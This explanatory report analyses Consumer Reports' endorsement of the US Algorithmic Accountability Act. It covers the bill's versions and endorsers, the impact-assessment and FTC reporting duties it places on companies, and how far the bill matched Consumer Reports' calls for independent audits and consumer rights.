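# Consumer Reports' endorsement of the federal Algorithmic Accountability Act

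## What did Consumer Reports endorse, and who else did?

The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require large companies to test the automated systems they use for decisions about jobs, housing, credit, health care and similar matters, and to report the results to a federal agency. Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products and lobbies for consumers, endorsed the versions introduced in February 2022 and September 2023. It used the same three sentences both times, calling the bill "an important foundation" for finding out whom algorithms affect and how.

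### The organizations and the terms

Consumer Reports grew out of a 1935 labor dispute at a product-testing organization in New Jersey, where employees lost their jobs for trying to form a union, according to Duke University Libraries' *Consumer Reports Archives Exhibitions*. Colleagues walked out in sympathy, and early in 1936 a group under the economist Colston Warne founded Consumers Union, which took the name Consumer Reports in 2012. It has about five million members. For fiscal year 2025, it reported testing more than 2,300 products and services, conducting over 80 national surveys and receiving $32.5 million in gifts from individual donors.

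Consumer Reports also has advocacy staff, who present its test and survey findings to companies, Congress and state legislatures. Its *David Butler*, a profile of the executive who oversees its government relations from Washington, describes the organization as nonpartisan. A campaign can run for years. In the one against the food coloring Red Dye No. 3, its advocates testified before officials, delivered a petition with 80,000 signatures and co-sponsored a 2023 California law. The federal ban came in 2025. Endorsing a bill takes much less work. The sponsor's office collects supporters' names and short quotes from some of them, then publishes them when the bill is introduced.

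The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, would write and enforce the Act's rules. Congress created it in 1914 to prevent unfair methods of competition. The FTC says it gained a broad mandate against unfair and deceptive practices in 1938 and the power to adopt rules for whole industries in 1975.

Suppose a large property company buys a score for everyone who applies for an apartment and turns down applicants below a cut-off. In the bill's terms, the software that produces the score is an automated decision system, meaning software or another computational process whose result serves as a basis for a decision or judgment. The choice of who gets the apartment is a critical decision, one with a significant effect on a person's access to, or the cost or terms of, something like housing, work, credit, education or health care. The whole procedure, including the score,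 the cut-off and whatever a human does in between, is an augmented critical decision process. The Office of Senator Tammy Baldwin's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 Section-by-Section* defines this as any activity that employs an automated decision system to make a critical decision. An impact assessment is a company's continuing study of its own system and the system's effects on consumers. Some of the bill's supporters said more than others about companies studying their own systems.

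The bill has several versions because a bill expires if it has not become law by the end of the two-year Congress in which it was introduced, as the Library of Congress' *Tip of the Congressional Iceberg Redux* (2020) explains. Sponsors who want to continue must introduce a new bill, often with revised text, and gather supporters again. An endorsement of the 2022 Act therefore did not automatically carry over to the 2023 Act.

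### The 2019 version

Senators Ron Wyden of Oregon and Cory Booker of New Jersey and Representative Yvette Clarke of New York, all Democrats, introduced the first version of the act on April 10, 2019. In *Wyden, Booker, Clarke Introduce Bill Requiring Companies To Target Bias* (2019), Wyden's office cited a recent federal housing discrimination charge against Facebook over advertisers' ability to exclude people by race, religion or disability. It also cited a Reuters report that Amazon had shut down a recruiting tool biased against women.

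On the Senate floor, Wyden (2019) described four components of the bill. The FTC would write rules requiring impact assessments of highly sensitive algorithms, including those already in use. Companies would assess how their algorithms and training data affected accuracy, fairness, bias, discrimination, privacy and security. They would also evaluate how well their information systems protected personal data, and they would correct any problems they found. The bill would cover companies under FTC jurisdiction with more than $50 million in annual revenue, as well as data brokers and companies with data on more than a million consumers or devices, regardless of revenue.

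Consumer Reports does not appear to have taken a public position on the 2019 Act. Wyden's office named three endorsers: the National Hispanic Media Coalition, Data for Black Lives, and Georgetown Law's center on privacy and technology. The office introduced them with the word "including", so the list was not meant to be complete. It omits the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, although EPIC (2025) says its support dates to 2019.

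Two months before the 2019 bill came out, Consumer Reports (2019) told the FTC that the Fair Credit Reporting Act already requires explainability for credit determinations, but that other important determinations "may be completely unregulated." In December 2020, with the 2019 Act about to expire, it circulated a petition, Consumer Reports' *Congress* (2020), which called for hearings on algorithmic bias with business executives, AI researchers and ethicists. Its stated goal was to start a conversation in government about guardrails. That would be an odd request from an organization already campaigning for a bill on the same subject, so the petition is weak evidence that Consumer Reports was not campaigning for one.

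The sponsors then rewrote the bill. According to the Office of Representative Yvette Clarke's *Clarke, Wyden and Booker Introduce Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022* (2022), they spoke with dozens of experts, advocacy groups and other stakeholders. They clarified which algorithms and companies the bill covered, gave priority to effects on consumers in the assessments, and gave more detail on how companies should structure their reports. Some supporters saw a draft well before the bill was introduced. William Robinson (2021), a vice president of IEEE-USA, which represents the American members of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), wrote to Wyden on December 22, 2021 to support what was then called the "Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2021."

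### One statement, two signatories

Senator Ron Wyden's office published its list of supporters, *Support for the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022* (2022), on February 3, 2022. Nandita Sampath, a policy analyst who worked on algorithmic accountability and bias, signed Consumer Reports' statement. She wrote that poorly designed algorithms can cause inaccurate outcomes, inconsistent results and serious discriminatory impacts, among other harms. She called the bill an "important foundation" that would give researchers and policymakers the tools to identify who is affected and how. Consumer Reports looked forward to continuing to work with the sponsors on "the most effective ways to mitigate algorithmic harm."

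This commits Consumer Reports to little beyond supporting the bill and the view that Congress should require some information about these systems to be made public. Sampath did not specify what should be built on the foundation. The tools would go to researchers and policymakers, not directly to rejected loan applicants, and mitigating harm is presented as work still to be done. Sampath took no position on whether a company can reliably judge its own system, whether the law should ban some systems altogether, or what remedy a wrongly rejected applicant should have. The word "continue" suggests that Consumer Reports was among the groups the sponsors had consulted, but Clarke's office did not name those groups.

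The sponsors promoted the bill in the same terms, so Consumer Reports' wording should not be read as reluctance. Wyden had called the 2019 Act "a critical first step", and Clarke's office announced that the 2022 Act would "set the stage" for later oversight by agencies and lawmakers. Several other endorsers also described the legislation as a step or as groundwork. Consumer Reports and the sponsors were describing a bill that would mainly produce information.

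The Office of Senator Ron Wyden republished the statement on September 21, 2023, in *Support for the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023*. Only the signature had changed, to that of Justin Brookman, Consumer Reports' director of technology policy. Such reuse was not unusual, and EPIC's republished statement still described what the Act "of 2022" would do. Other supporters wrote new statements, several of which discussed generative AI. It had become a public concern in the meantime, and the sponsors now stressed that the bill covered it when companies used it for critical decisions. The 2023 statement is therefore good evidence that Consumer Reports still backed the bill, now under a more senior name, but it doesn't show what the organization thought about the changes between the two texts.

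### The other endorsers

The 2022 list has 19 names, including two individuals, and the 2023 list has 16, including one. The table sorts both lists by kind, alongside the six organizations that the Office of Representative Yvette Clarke (2025) named when she introduced the latest version of the bill in the House.

| Kind | February 2022 | September 2023 | September 2025 (House) |
|---|---|---|---|
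| Civil rights | Color of Change; National Hispanic Media Coalition; AI for the People | Color of Change; National Hispanic Media Coalition; Anti-Defamation League | Color of Change; AI for the People; Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law |
| Privacy and technology policy | EPIC; Access Now; Accountable Tech; Center for Democracy and Technology; Fight for the Future; Open Technology Institute | The same six, and Encode Justice | EPIC; Demand Progress |
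| Consumers and tenants | Consumer Reports; US PIRG; JustFix | Consumer Reports; US PIRG | Consumer Federation of America |
| Engineering and research | IEEE; Montreal AI Ethics Institute; OpenMined; Brandie Nonnecke | IEEE; Montreal AI Ethics Institute | None |
| Auditing, compliance and consulting | Parity AI; Credo AI; Aerica Shimizu Banks | Vera (formerly Parity AI); Aerica Shimizu Banks | None |

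The bill had 19 listed supporters in 2022 and 16 in 2023. Fourteen were on both lists, counting Parity AI under its new name, and two were new. None of the five that dropped off seems to have explained why. They may have changed their minds, for example, or just not answered an email. Clarke's press release of February 2022 lists only 16 supporters, because it omits the Open Technology Institute, AI for the People and the National Hispanic Media Coalition, all of which are in the support document that Wyden's office had released four days earlier. Comparing only the press releases would therefore suggest that the number of supporters had not changed.

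Some of their reasons are much more concrete than others. Georges Clement, executive director of JustFix, which works with renters, wrote that three or four companies control the algorithms landlords use to screen tenants, and that these often rely on credit information with no bearing on whether someone can pay the rent. He said the algorithms mix up people with common names or attach the wrong credit record, and that tenants get no chance to dispute the result. Clement wanted the Act to reveal the algorithms' input data, testing procedures and adverse effects.

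Arisha Hatch of Color of Change, a racial justice group, wrote about discrimination against Black people in health care, housing, education and employment. Hatch valued the powers and resources that the FTC would get, and was franker than most about the limits of self-assessment, calling companies' own audits "a first step but prevention will be key." Access Now, a digital rights group, went further than asking companies to study their automated systems. In 2023 its policy counsel, Willmary Escoto, argued for banning systems that are incompatible with human rights.

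The engineers' reasons were more technical. Robinson welcomed the revised text as an improvement on the 2019 version and listed what companies would now have to disclose to the FTC, including documentation of performance tests and the steps they take to reduce harm to consumers. The letter also asked that companies be required to disclose any conflict of interest between an algorithm and the consumers it deals with. Wyden's office quoted the praise but not this request. A supporters' list is unlikely to include endorsers' reservations, so the other short statements there, including Consumer Reports', may also leave some out.

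Not every endorser's reasons match what the Act covers. The Anti-Defamation League joined the endorsers in 2023, and Yaël Eisenstat's statement for the group was mainly about social media platforms whose AI systems had at times spread hate and antisemitism. The Act would mostly not apply to social media feeds, because they don't decide whether someone gets a job or a mortgage.

Two of the 2022 endorsers, Parity AI and Credo AI, had a commercial interest in the bill. Parity's chief executive, Liz O'Sullivan, openly described the company as "an algorithm auditing platform", and Credo sells software that helps companies govern their AI and comply with rules about it. A law requiring large companies to keep studying their systems benefits businesses that sell help with that work, so these two endorsements are weak evidence that impact assessments protect consumers. But O'Sullivan, unlike most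 of the other endorsers, had experience examining such systems, and she reported that Parity had seen their "troubling underside."

Consumer Reports' statement is among the more general, singling out no industry or group of victims. It lists discrimination after inaccurate and inconsistent results, which are the complaints one would expect from an organization that tests products.

### The 2025 list

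Wyden introduced the 2025 Act in the Senate on June 25 with seven co-sponsors, according to the U.S. Congress' *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025). Clarke introduced it in the House on September 19. Her list of six endorsers does not include Consumer Reports. Wyden's office does not seem to have published a list for the Senate bill, and Consumer Reports does not seem to have issued its own statement on the 2025 version.

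Consumer Reports' endorsement is on record for 2022 and 2023 but not for 2025. Its absence from Clarke's list does not show that it withdrew its support. Of the 16 supporters from 2023, only EPIC and Color of Change are on her list. The 14 missing include Consumer Reports, Access Now, IEEE and the Center for Democracy and Technology. AI for the People was missing from the 2023 list but is back on Clarke's.

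Consumer Reports was still concerned about the problem a month before Clarke's announcement. In its position paper *Erroneous and Unfair AI Decision Systems* (2025), it complained that consumers are often "completely in the dark" when AI systems make life-altering decisions about them, and that companies don't have to test their products before selling them. It pointed to a state law, Colorado's SB 205 of 2024, which requires companies to notify consumers when they use such technology. By then, Consumer Reports was working on legislation about AI decisions in several states.

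## What would the bill have required of companies?

The 2022 and 2023 versions of the Act would have required large companies to assess their automated systems, try to fix serious harms to consumers, and report to the FTC each year. Neither version banned any kind of system or set a maximum error rate. A company would have had to file its first report before putting a new system into use, but it would not have had to wait for the FTC's approval.

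The 2022 and 2023 versions of the bill seem to impose the same duties. The *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023* (U.S. Congress, 2023) has eleven sections on the same subjects, in the same order, as the 2022 Act that the Office of Senator Tammy Baldwin summarized. Its size thresholds match those that *US Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 vs. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Mökander, Juneja and colleagues, 2022) gives for the earlier text. The sponsors stressed generative AI in 2023, but the bill needed no new wording to cover it because the 2022 definition of an automated decision system was already broad enough.

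The House bills matched the Senate ones. The Lobby's bill-tracking page *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022* lists that year's House bill as identical to the Senate's, and MeriTalk (2023) reported that Clarke had introduced "the same measure" in 2023.

### Which companies and which decisions

A company that uses an automated decision system to make critical decisions is a covered entity if it has more than $50 million in average annual gross receipts over the previous three tax years, has more than $250 million in equity value, or uses identifying information about more than 1 million consumers, households or devices to develop or run such systems. A company that a covered entity substantially owns or controls is also covered. A company that drops below the thresholds stays covered for three more years.

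The thresholds are lower for suppliers. A company that sells or licenses an automated decision system is a covered entity if it has more than $5 million in receipts or $25 million in equity value and expects a customer that meets one of the higher thresholds to use the system for critical decisions.

Suppose a supplier with $8 million in annual receipts and data on 200,000 people sells tenant scores to a landlord with $60 million in receipts. The landlord meets the $50 million test. The supplier is too small to meet any of the three main tests, but the bill covers it too because it has more than $5 million in receipts and a large customer. If the landlord had only $40 million in receipts and met neither of the other tests, the bill would not cover it, and would cover the supplier only if the supplier had another large customer. Because a supplier may not know its customers' size, the bill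 requires the landlord to disclose that it is a covered entity.

The office of Senator Wyden, one of the bill's sponsors, cited a similar case in a summary titled *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023*. A lawsuit alleged that a tenant-screening system turned down Black and Hispanic renters disproportionately. According to the suit, the system relied on credit history and ignored the federal housing vouchers that would have helped pay the rent.

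Mökander and colleagues thought it unclear whether a large company could avoid the bill by contracting out its automated decisions to a small one. The supplier clause would have prevented much of this. It exempted only very small suppliers, and a landlord that bought a score from another company would still have had to assess its own decision procedure.

To be a covered entity, a company must be under FTC jurisdiction as well as large enough. The *Federal Trade Commission Act*, reproduced in GovInfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, excludes banks, savings and loan institutions, federal credit unions, airlines and common carriers from that jurisdiction. It also defines a corporation as a body organized to do business for its own profit or that of its members. BBB Programs, which runs a certification program for companies under FTC jurisdiction, therefore lists most nonprofits as outside it.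 Government agencies are also outside it. Mökander and colleagues gave the example of local governments that use software to help choose which families to investigate for child welfare.

These exclusions take a good deal out of the list of critical decisions, which covers the following:

- education and vocational training, including tests and certification
- employment, the management of workers, and self-employment
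- essential utilities, such as electricity, water, internet access and transportation
- family planning, including adoption and reproductive services
- financial services, including mortgages and other credit
- health care, including mental, dental and vision care
- housing and lodging, including short-term rentals
- legal services, including private arbitration and mediation
- anything else that the FTC finds, by rule, to have a comparable effect on a person's life

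Credit is on the list, but a bank that scores loan applicants with its own software would not be a covered entity, though a nonbank mortgage company could be. Most nonprofit hospitals and universities would also be exempt. Their suppliers might still be covered, because the supplier clause depends on the customer's size and use of the system and does not clearly require the customer to be under FTC jurisdiction.

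Within these limits, the definitions are broad. A decision counts if it affects access to something or its cost or terms, so a score that only raised an applicant's deposit would qualify. The software need only supply "a basis" for the decision, so a landlord could not avoid coverage by having an employee sign off on each rejection. Simple rules-based programs count as well as machine learning. Mökander and colleagues praised this approach because it avoids having to define artificial intelligence.

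### The assessment, step by step

A landlord that used a supplier's score to screen tenants would have to assess its screening procedure before using it and keep assessing it afterward. The supplier would have to assess the score. Because the bill counts offering a system for sale as deploying it, the supplier's first report would be due before its first sale.

A company assessing a new procedure would start with the one it replaces. If the landlord's staff used to read applications and call previous landlords, the company would describe that method, any harm it was known to cause, and why a score is needed. Mökander and colleagues welcomed this comparison because human judgment has its own biases and software can sometimes be fairer.

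Companies would also have to "meaningfully consult" their own employees and independent outsiders, such as technology experts and advocates for affected groups, as often as necessary. They could choose how to do this, for example by commissioning an independent audit or asking for feedback. They would have to record whom they consulted and when, any legal or financial agreement with those people, and which of their recommendations they rejected and why.

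The privacy tests would have covered how much personal data the system uses, how long the company stores the data and the resulting decisions, how it secures them, and what harm might follow.

To evaluate a system's performance, a company would have had to write down how it defines and measures success, then review how the system performs in tests and in actual use, and compare the two. It could have skipped any of these steps if it explained why. An explanation might be fair for tenant scores, because a landlord rarely finds out whether the people it turned away would have paid their rent. The supplier of the score can avoid this problem in tests by scoring past tenants whose payment records it knows. Suppose it does this using the landlord's cut-off and finds that the score would have rejected 4% of the reliable payers in one group and 9% in another.

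The bill would have required companies to evaluate that gap, known as differential performance, by race, color, sex, gender, age, disability, religion, family status, socioeconomic status and veteran status, and by combinations of these. The requirement covered only characteristics "for which the covered entity has information." According to Mökander and colleagues, a company could get around it by no longer collecting the information or by defining performance narrowly. For example, a lender could approve the same share of applicants in every group but give some groups smaller loans.

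Both objections have merit. On the first, the bill mentions inferring characteristics from substitutes such as ZIP codes, so a company without racial data could still estimate race. But it would not have to, because the bill also accepts, as a reason for not testing, that demographic data is too sensitive to collect or infer. The second tactic would be visible to the FTC, which would receive the company's definition of success along with its results.

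A company would also have to document where its data came from, whether the people concerned consented, how well the data represents the population the system is used on, and what alternatives the company considered. A supplier of tenant scores would have to explain its use of credit files in this documentation. The company would also have to train its staff on known harms and consider whether to forbid some uses of the product.

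The step on consumers' rights would require a company to assess how far it gives people clear notice that it uses the system, a way to opt out, and a way to contest or appeal a decision. The company would not have to provide any of these. A landlord with no appeals process, for example, could meet that part of the requirement by recording that it had none. The landlord would also have to document complaints and whatever it told applicants about the factors behind a decision, including which ones would have changed the result.

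Finally, the company must identify likely material harms to consumers and document what it did about each, which could include taking the system off the market. If it leaves a harm in place, it must explain why, including what compelling, non-discriminatory interest justifies the harm and why nothing else would serve that interest. It must also list any assessment steps it tried but found infeasible.

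### "To the extent possible" and "attempt to"

The phrase "to the extent possible" qualifies every step of the assessment, the duty to consult, and the contents of the report to the FTC. Mökander and colleagues warned that such qualifiers could weaken the bill. Baldwin's office defended the flexibility, saying that impact assessment is still a new practice with no settled standard for what is "good enough", and that some companies will not be able to complete every step. The bill therefore requires companies to record any steps they could not complete.

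The record is some check on the company, which would have to include it in its report to the FTC. A supplier that claimed it could not test its scores by race would have to tell the FTC so and give a reason. "Possible" is also a fairly strict word, since an expensive test is still possible. But the FTC would have to consider the administrative burden on companies when it wrote the rules, and it could allow incomplete reports. It would also often need information that only the company has to judge whether a step was infeasible.

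If a procedure is likely to have a material negative impact, with legal or similarly significant effects on someone's life, the company would only have to "attempt to eliminate or mitigate" that impact in a timely manner. The landlord might ask the supplier to give credit history less weight, or have staff review applicants just below the cut-off. If the wrongful rejection rates then fell from 4% and 9% to 4% and 7%, the landlord would have mitigated the harm, and no provision specifies how small the remaining gap must be. If nothing worked, the landlord could keep using the score and record its reasons. Laws against housing discrimination would still apply, and might well be stricter.

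### What the company keeps, what the FTC receives and what the public sees

Under section 4(c), the Act does not require a company to give the FTC or the public anything from its full assessment beyond the contents of the summary report. The company may publish more, provided this does not violate anyone's privacy. It must keep its records until three years after it stops using the system. Baldwin's office gave the period as five years in its summary, but it is three in the bill's text.

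Section 4(c) limits only what the Act itself requires. The FTC would keep its powers under other laws, and state attorneys general would keep their power to make companies hand over documents. So an investigator with a case against the landlord could probably still obtain the full assessment.

Companies would send the summary report to the FTC before deploying a new system and then every year. The bill lists eleven kinds of information for the report, and the FTC could add others, so Mökander and colleagues were only partly right that the bill left the FTC to decide what companies would submit. The list includes the results of performance tests and the evaluation of differential performance, so the FTC would receive the 4% and 9% figures. It would also learn of any likely harm the company had identified and the steps taken against it. The FTC would share the reports privately with federal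 standards and science officials, and with whichever agency regulates that kind of decision.

The public repository would show much less. The table follows the tenant-screening case through all three layers.

| Information | Full assessment (company) | Summary report (FTC) | Public repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision that the system is used for | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sources of the data | Yes | Yes | Yes, to the extent possible |
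| Type of metric, here the wrongful rejection rate | Yes | Yes | Yes, to the extent possible |
| The results, 4% and 9% | Yes | Yes | Not required |
| Likely harms and steps taken against them | Yes | Yes | Not required |
| Outsiders' advice that the company rejected | Yes | Not required | Not required |
| Applicants' complaints and appeals | Yes | Not required | Not required |
| Link to instructions for appealing or opting out | If there are any | If there are any | If there are any |

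The other required fields in the repository are the company's name and website and any uses of the system that the company has publicly prohibited. An applicant who looked up the landlord would learn that it uses an automated system to choose tenants, roughly where the data comes from, and that someone measures wrongful rejections, but not how many there were or which group had more of them. The entry might not identify the score the landlord bought, because the bill lets the FTC decide what information, "if any", to include about specific systems.

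The bill would require the repository to list only the type of metric, although Senator Wyden's office wrote in its 2023 summary that the repository would contain "high level metrics", which a reader could easily take to mean results. The required fields appear to be a minimum, so the FTC might be able to add error rates. But the bill also describes the contents as a "limited subset" of the reports and calls for the FTC to consider how to minimize commercial risk to companies, which would give the landlord grounds to object. The FTC's annual report on the summary reports would not supply the results either, since it would contain only broad trends, aggregated statistics and anonymized lessons.

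### Enforcement, staff and state law

Breaking the rules would count as an unfair or deceptive practice, like breaking the FTC's other consumer protection rules. The landlord would violate the Act if it skipped the assessment, failed to file a report, or made no attempt to reduce a serious harm, but the gap between 4% and 9% would not in itself be a violation. The landlord could not avoid its duties through a term in a lease or a contract with the supplier.

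The FTC can sue for civil penalties when a company knew that it was breaking such a rule, or when the circumstances imply that it knew. The maximum is $53,088 per violation, according to eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025). One penalty would be less than 0.1% of the landlord's annual receipts, so the deterrent would depend heavily on how many violations the FTC could prove. State attorneys general and other state-authorized officials could also sue in federal court on behalf of residents. They would normally have to notify the FTC first, and it could join the case. The bill gives a rejected applicant no right to sue.

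The bill would create a Bureau of Technology at the FTC, led by a chief technologist, to do this work. The FTC chair would have to appoint at least 50 people to the bureau within two years of enactment, and could appoint 25 more to the division that enforces consumer protection orders. The sponsors advertised this as 75 new staff, although the last 25 are optional. The bill only authorizes the spending, so Congress would have to provide the money separately.

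Seventy-five people would be a noticeable addition to the FTC. Jody Godoy of Reuters reported in 2025 that the agency had 1,221 full-time employees and that its chair, Andrew Ferguson, considered about 1,100 a healthy number for its funding. The agency already has an Office of Technology, which the FTC's *Bureau Directors* lists with an acting chief. But the FTC (2026) told a Senate committee that three bureaus and a policy planning office carry out its work, and did not mention the Office of Technology among them. A bureau created by Congress would be more secure than that office.

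Section 11 of the Act does not preempt any state, tribal, city or local law, so a state could require companies to provide the notice and appeals that the Act only has them evaluate.

### The timetable

The FTC would have had two years from enactment to write the rules, which would have taken effect two years after that, so companies would have had up to four years before they had to do anything. The repository would have opened to the public within another 180 days, and the first annual report would have followed within a year of the rules taking effect.

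If Congress had passed the 2022 Act on the day it was introduced and the FTC had taken all the time allowed, the rules would have taken effect for companies in February 2026, and applicants could have searched the repository by August 2026. On the same assumptions, the 2023 Act's rules would have taken effect in September 2027, and the repository would have opened by March 2028.

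## Why did Consumer Reports support the bill, and how well did it fit its aims?

Consumer Reports supported the Act mainly as a way of getting information. It argues that algorithms make serious mistakes, that the people affected usually cannot detect these mistakes, and that lawmakers need to know more before they can choose good remedies. The Act would have supplied some of this information, mostly to the FTC. But in other papers Consumer Reports has asked for things the Act would not have required, including published test results, a right to appeal, and audits by someone other than the company that makes or uses a system.

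### The argument for the bill

Consumer Reports made only the first and last points of this argument in its endorsement: that algorithms can be inaccurate, inconsistent and discriminatory, and that the bill would help researchers and policymakers find out whom the algorithms affect. The examples and the steps in between come from papers about algorithms in general.

In its August 2025 position paper, Consumer Reports described a sepsis-prediction algorithm, used by many hospitals, that was only slightly more accurate than flipping a coin. A résumé-screening program had identified having played high school lacrosse and being named Jared as the two best predictors of job performance. In testimony on a New York proposal, Consumer Reports (2024) noted that people had sued AI background-check companies over mistakes that made them lose jobs and income.

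Nandita Sampath, who signed the 2022 endorsement, gave a subtler example that October in *Opening Black Boxes*, a paper for Consumer Reports. A hospital algorithm gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally sick white patients because it relied on the past cost of each patient's care, and less had been spent on Black patients. Such an algorithm can predict costs accurately but misjudge which patients need help.

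The hospital algorithm would be a hard case for the Act. A supplier that defined success as predicting costs well might find little difference between groups and report that to the FTC. Independent researchers found the algorithm's bias.

Sampath also argued that the people affected cannot see what went wrong. In Sampath's example, a résumé screener rejects a woman, who has no way of knowing that it let through a man with similar experience. Civil rights law already prohibits discrimination in employment, housing and lending, but it is little use to people who cannot tell that they were discriminated against. Companies typically do not have to disclose how they trained an algorithm, what problems they found or what they did about them. Sampath concluded that regulators and the public need to know how algorithms work, and how much they discriminate, before anyone can regulate them effectively.

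This conclusion is only partly convincing. Lawmakers may well need data to decide what error rate to allow in a tenant score, but they don't need it to decide that a rejected tenant should get an explanation. Without waiting for such data, Consumer Reports proposed in *CR Publishes Artificial Intelligence Policy Recommendations* that companies should have to explain adverse decisions clearly enough for people to spot inaccurate information, and that they should not use tools too complex to explain this way for consequential decisions. The need for information is a good reason to pass the Act but a poor reason to delay other protections, and the endorsement does not suggest delaying them.

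### Lehman's testimony and a later survey

Laurel Lehman testified for Consumer Reports before a House subcommittee on March 1, 2022, less than a month after the endorsement. House Energy and Commerce Democrats' *Hearing on "Holding Big Tech Accountable"* lists the Act as one of five bills on the agenda. Another would have banned surveillance advertising, so her testimony can't be taken as an argument for the Act alone.

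Car safety tests are a natural comparison for Consumer Reports, which buys and tests cars. The comparison partly fits the Act, because American carmakers certify their own cars, much as the Act would have had companies assess their own algorithms. But carmakers must certify that their cars meet federal safety standards, and anyone who doubts the result can buy the car and test it. The Act set no standard for a tenant score to meet, and outsiders cannot easily obtain the score to check it.

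Consumer Reports also surveyed more than 4,000 Americans for a June 2026 white paper on generative AI and consumer welfare. The paper came out almost three years after the second endorsement, so it can hardly have been a reason for backing the bill.

### What Consumer Reports wanted from a law

In *Opening Black Boxes*, Sampath argued that the government must set the standards for testing and auditing algorithms, particularly those with significant legal effects. Government agencies would do the audits themselves or accredit private companies to do them. The Department of Housing and Urban Development would design the audit for algorithms covered by the Fair Housing Act, such as those that score tenants. Under the Algorithmic Accountability Act, the landlord and its supplier would largely design their own tests, within the FTC's rules.

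Sampath expected such a system to be a long way off, and wanted the law to protect outside researchers in the meantime. Researchers can test a tenant score by creating fake applicants who differ in a single characteristic, but this may breach a website's terms of service and they risk a lawsuit. Laws against hacking and copyright infringement add to the risk. A company can also block researchers, as Facebook did when it disabled the accounts of a New York University team that was collecting political ads from volunteers' feeds. Sampath wanted exemptions for good-faith research and, for the most sensitive uses, public access to code and training data, but the Act provided neither.

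A footnote in the paper lists the Act among proposals that "would require auditing". This is true only if a company's study of its own system counts as an audit, but Sampath called for independent audits in the main text.

Consumer Reports openly criticized a similar state bill, the Massachusetts Legislature's *Bill H.4029*, which covered data brokers and companies with personal information on more than a million consumers or devices. Its testimony supported the bill's goals but recommended changes so that it would do more to reduce harm and capture "the full extent of concerning algorithms." The bill died after going to a study order in June 2022, according to LegiScan's *MA H4029* (2021). The bill's coverage closely resembles the 2019 Act's, including the $50 million revenue threshold, so its drafters probably borrowed from that version. The testimony is therefore better evidence of what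 Consumer Reports thought of the 2019 approach than of what it thought of the 2022 text, after the federal sponsors had revised the coverage.

Consumer Reports gave its most detailed statement of what it wanted in June 2023, in response to a request for comments on AI accountability from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy. In *Comments of Consumer Reports*, Schwartz and Brookman (2023) argued that regulation needs three parts. Regulators should restrict or ban uses that are too dangerous. Companies should have to submit high-risk systems to rigorous independent tests against benchmarks for accuracy, fairness, privacy and other qualities, and the results should be public. Individuals should have rights, including notice, an explanation and a way to contest the outcome.

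Justin Brookman signed the endorsement of the 2023 Act three months later. The Act had no bans or new rights for individuals and did not require its tests to be independent, so he must have known that it fell well short of what he had just recommended. The NTIA comments do not discuss the Act, but they say that Consumer Reports had supported incremental steps in the states while there was no unified federal approach. The endorsement looks like the same policy applied to Congress.

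The table compares the Act with demands from *Opening Black Boxes* (2022), the NTIA comments (2023) and the position paper (2025).

| Demand | Made in | What the Act would have required |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before release and regularly afterward | 2025 | Yes, by the company itself |
| Independent audits | 2022, 2023 | Optional, as one way of consulting outsiders |
| Government standards or benchmarks | 2022, 2023 | FTC rules on how to assess and report, but no pass mark |
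| Regular reports to a regulator | 2023 | Yes, a summary every year |
| Public test results | 2022, 2023 | No, only the type of metric |
| Notice and explanation for the person affected | 2023, 2025 | No, but the company must assess what it provides |
| A way to contest or appeal a decision | 2023, 2025 | No, but the company must assess what it provides |
| Legal protection for outside researchers | 2022, 2023 | No |
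| More resources for enforcement | 2023, 2025 | At least 50 new FTC staff, if Congress provides the money |

The Act fit Consumer Reports' aims best on testing and reporting to a regulator, and least well on provisions a rejected applicant could use. The position paper is closer to the Act than the earlier papers are in that it asks companies to test their products and doesn't specify that someone else should do it. This may just be because the paper is short. In its policy recommendations, Consumer Reports asked for both independent tests and companies' own impact assessments, which suggests that it saw self-assessment as useful but not enough. The position paper goes further than the Act on enforcement, asking for either an individual right to sue or well-funded enforcement by state offices.

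### Should companies grade themselves?

Consumer Reports' own staff made much of the case for the obvious objection to the Act, that it lets companies assess their own systems. Schwartz and Brookman wrote that checking whether companies have "merely thought about" possible harms is "wholly insufficient". They cited Facebook, where the whistleblower Frances Haugen had revealed that the company knew of several harms from its services and failed to act. They argued that an assessment is less likely to change a harmful practice the more a company's revenue depends on it.

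Schwartz and Brookman had seen the problem in state privacy laws. Nine of the eleven comprehensive laws that states had passed by then required some kind of risk assessment. But a company had to produce its assessment only during a regulator's investigation, the public could not see it, and the company could decide for itself that the benefits outweighed the harms. They expected companies to write "anodyne documents" and treat the process as a formality.

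The Act would have fixed part of this. Schwartz and Brookman wanted companies, at a minimum, to send their assessments to the regulator on an ongoing basis. The Act would have required at least a yearly summary, whether or not the FTC suspected a problem, and would have required companies to try to reduce serious harms. But Schwartz and Brookman doubted that even a large federal regulator could closely monitor all the assessments, so they thought it crucial that the public could read them too, except for trade secrets. The Act's public repository would not have given the public that access.

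Independent audits also have problems, because a company that pays its auditor can decide which product the auditor examines and how much information to hand over. Sampath's example was HireVue, which sold software that it claimed could analyze job applicants' faces in video interviews. Facing heavy criticism, HireVue hired an auditor to examine only one narrow hiring test, then announced that the audit had been a success. The Act would have made it harder to choose only a flattering system, because a company would have had to assess every system it used for critical decisions.

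Audits are also expensive. Schwartz and Brookman cited an FTC representative's estimate, more than a decade old, that privacy audits of Facebook and Google would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and they expected broader audits of newer technology to cost substantially more. Google and Facebook can easily afford that, but the Act would also cover a supplier of tenant scores with $8 million in annual receipts, for which it would be a serious expense.

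Some critics doubt that audits of any kind are the right goal. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of the technology industry, argued for "moving beyond audits" in April 2023. Schwartz and Brookman cited that argument when they warned that new oversight laws could create an accountability regime "on paper only" unless the FTC got much more money, and that large technology companies seemed to be leading policymakers toward such a regime. If AI Now is right, adding independent audits to the Act would not be enough to fix it.

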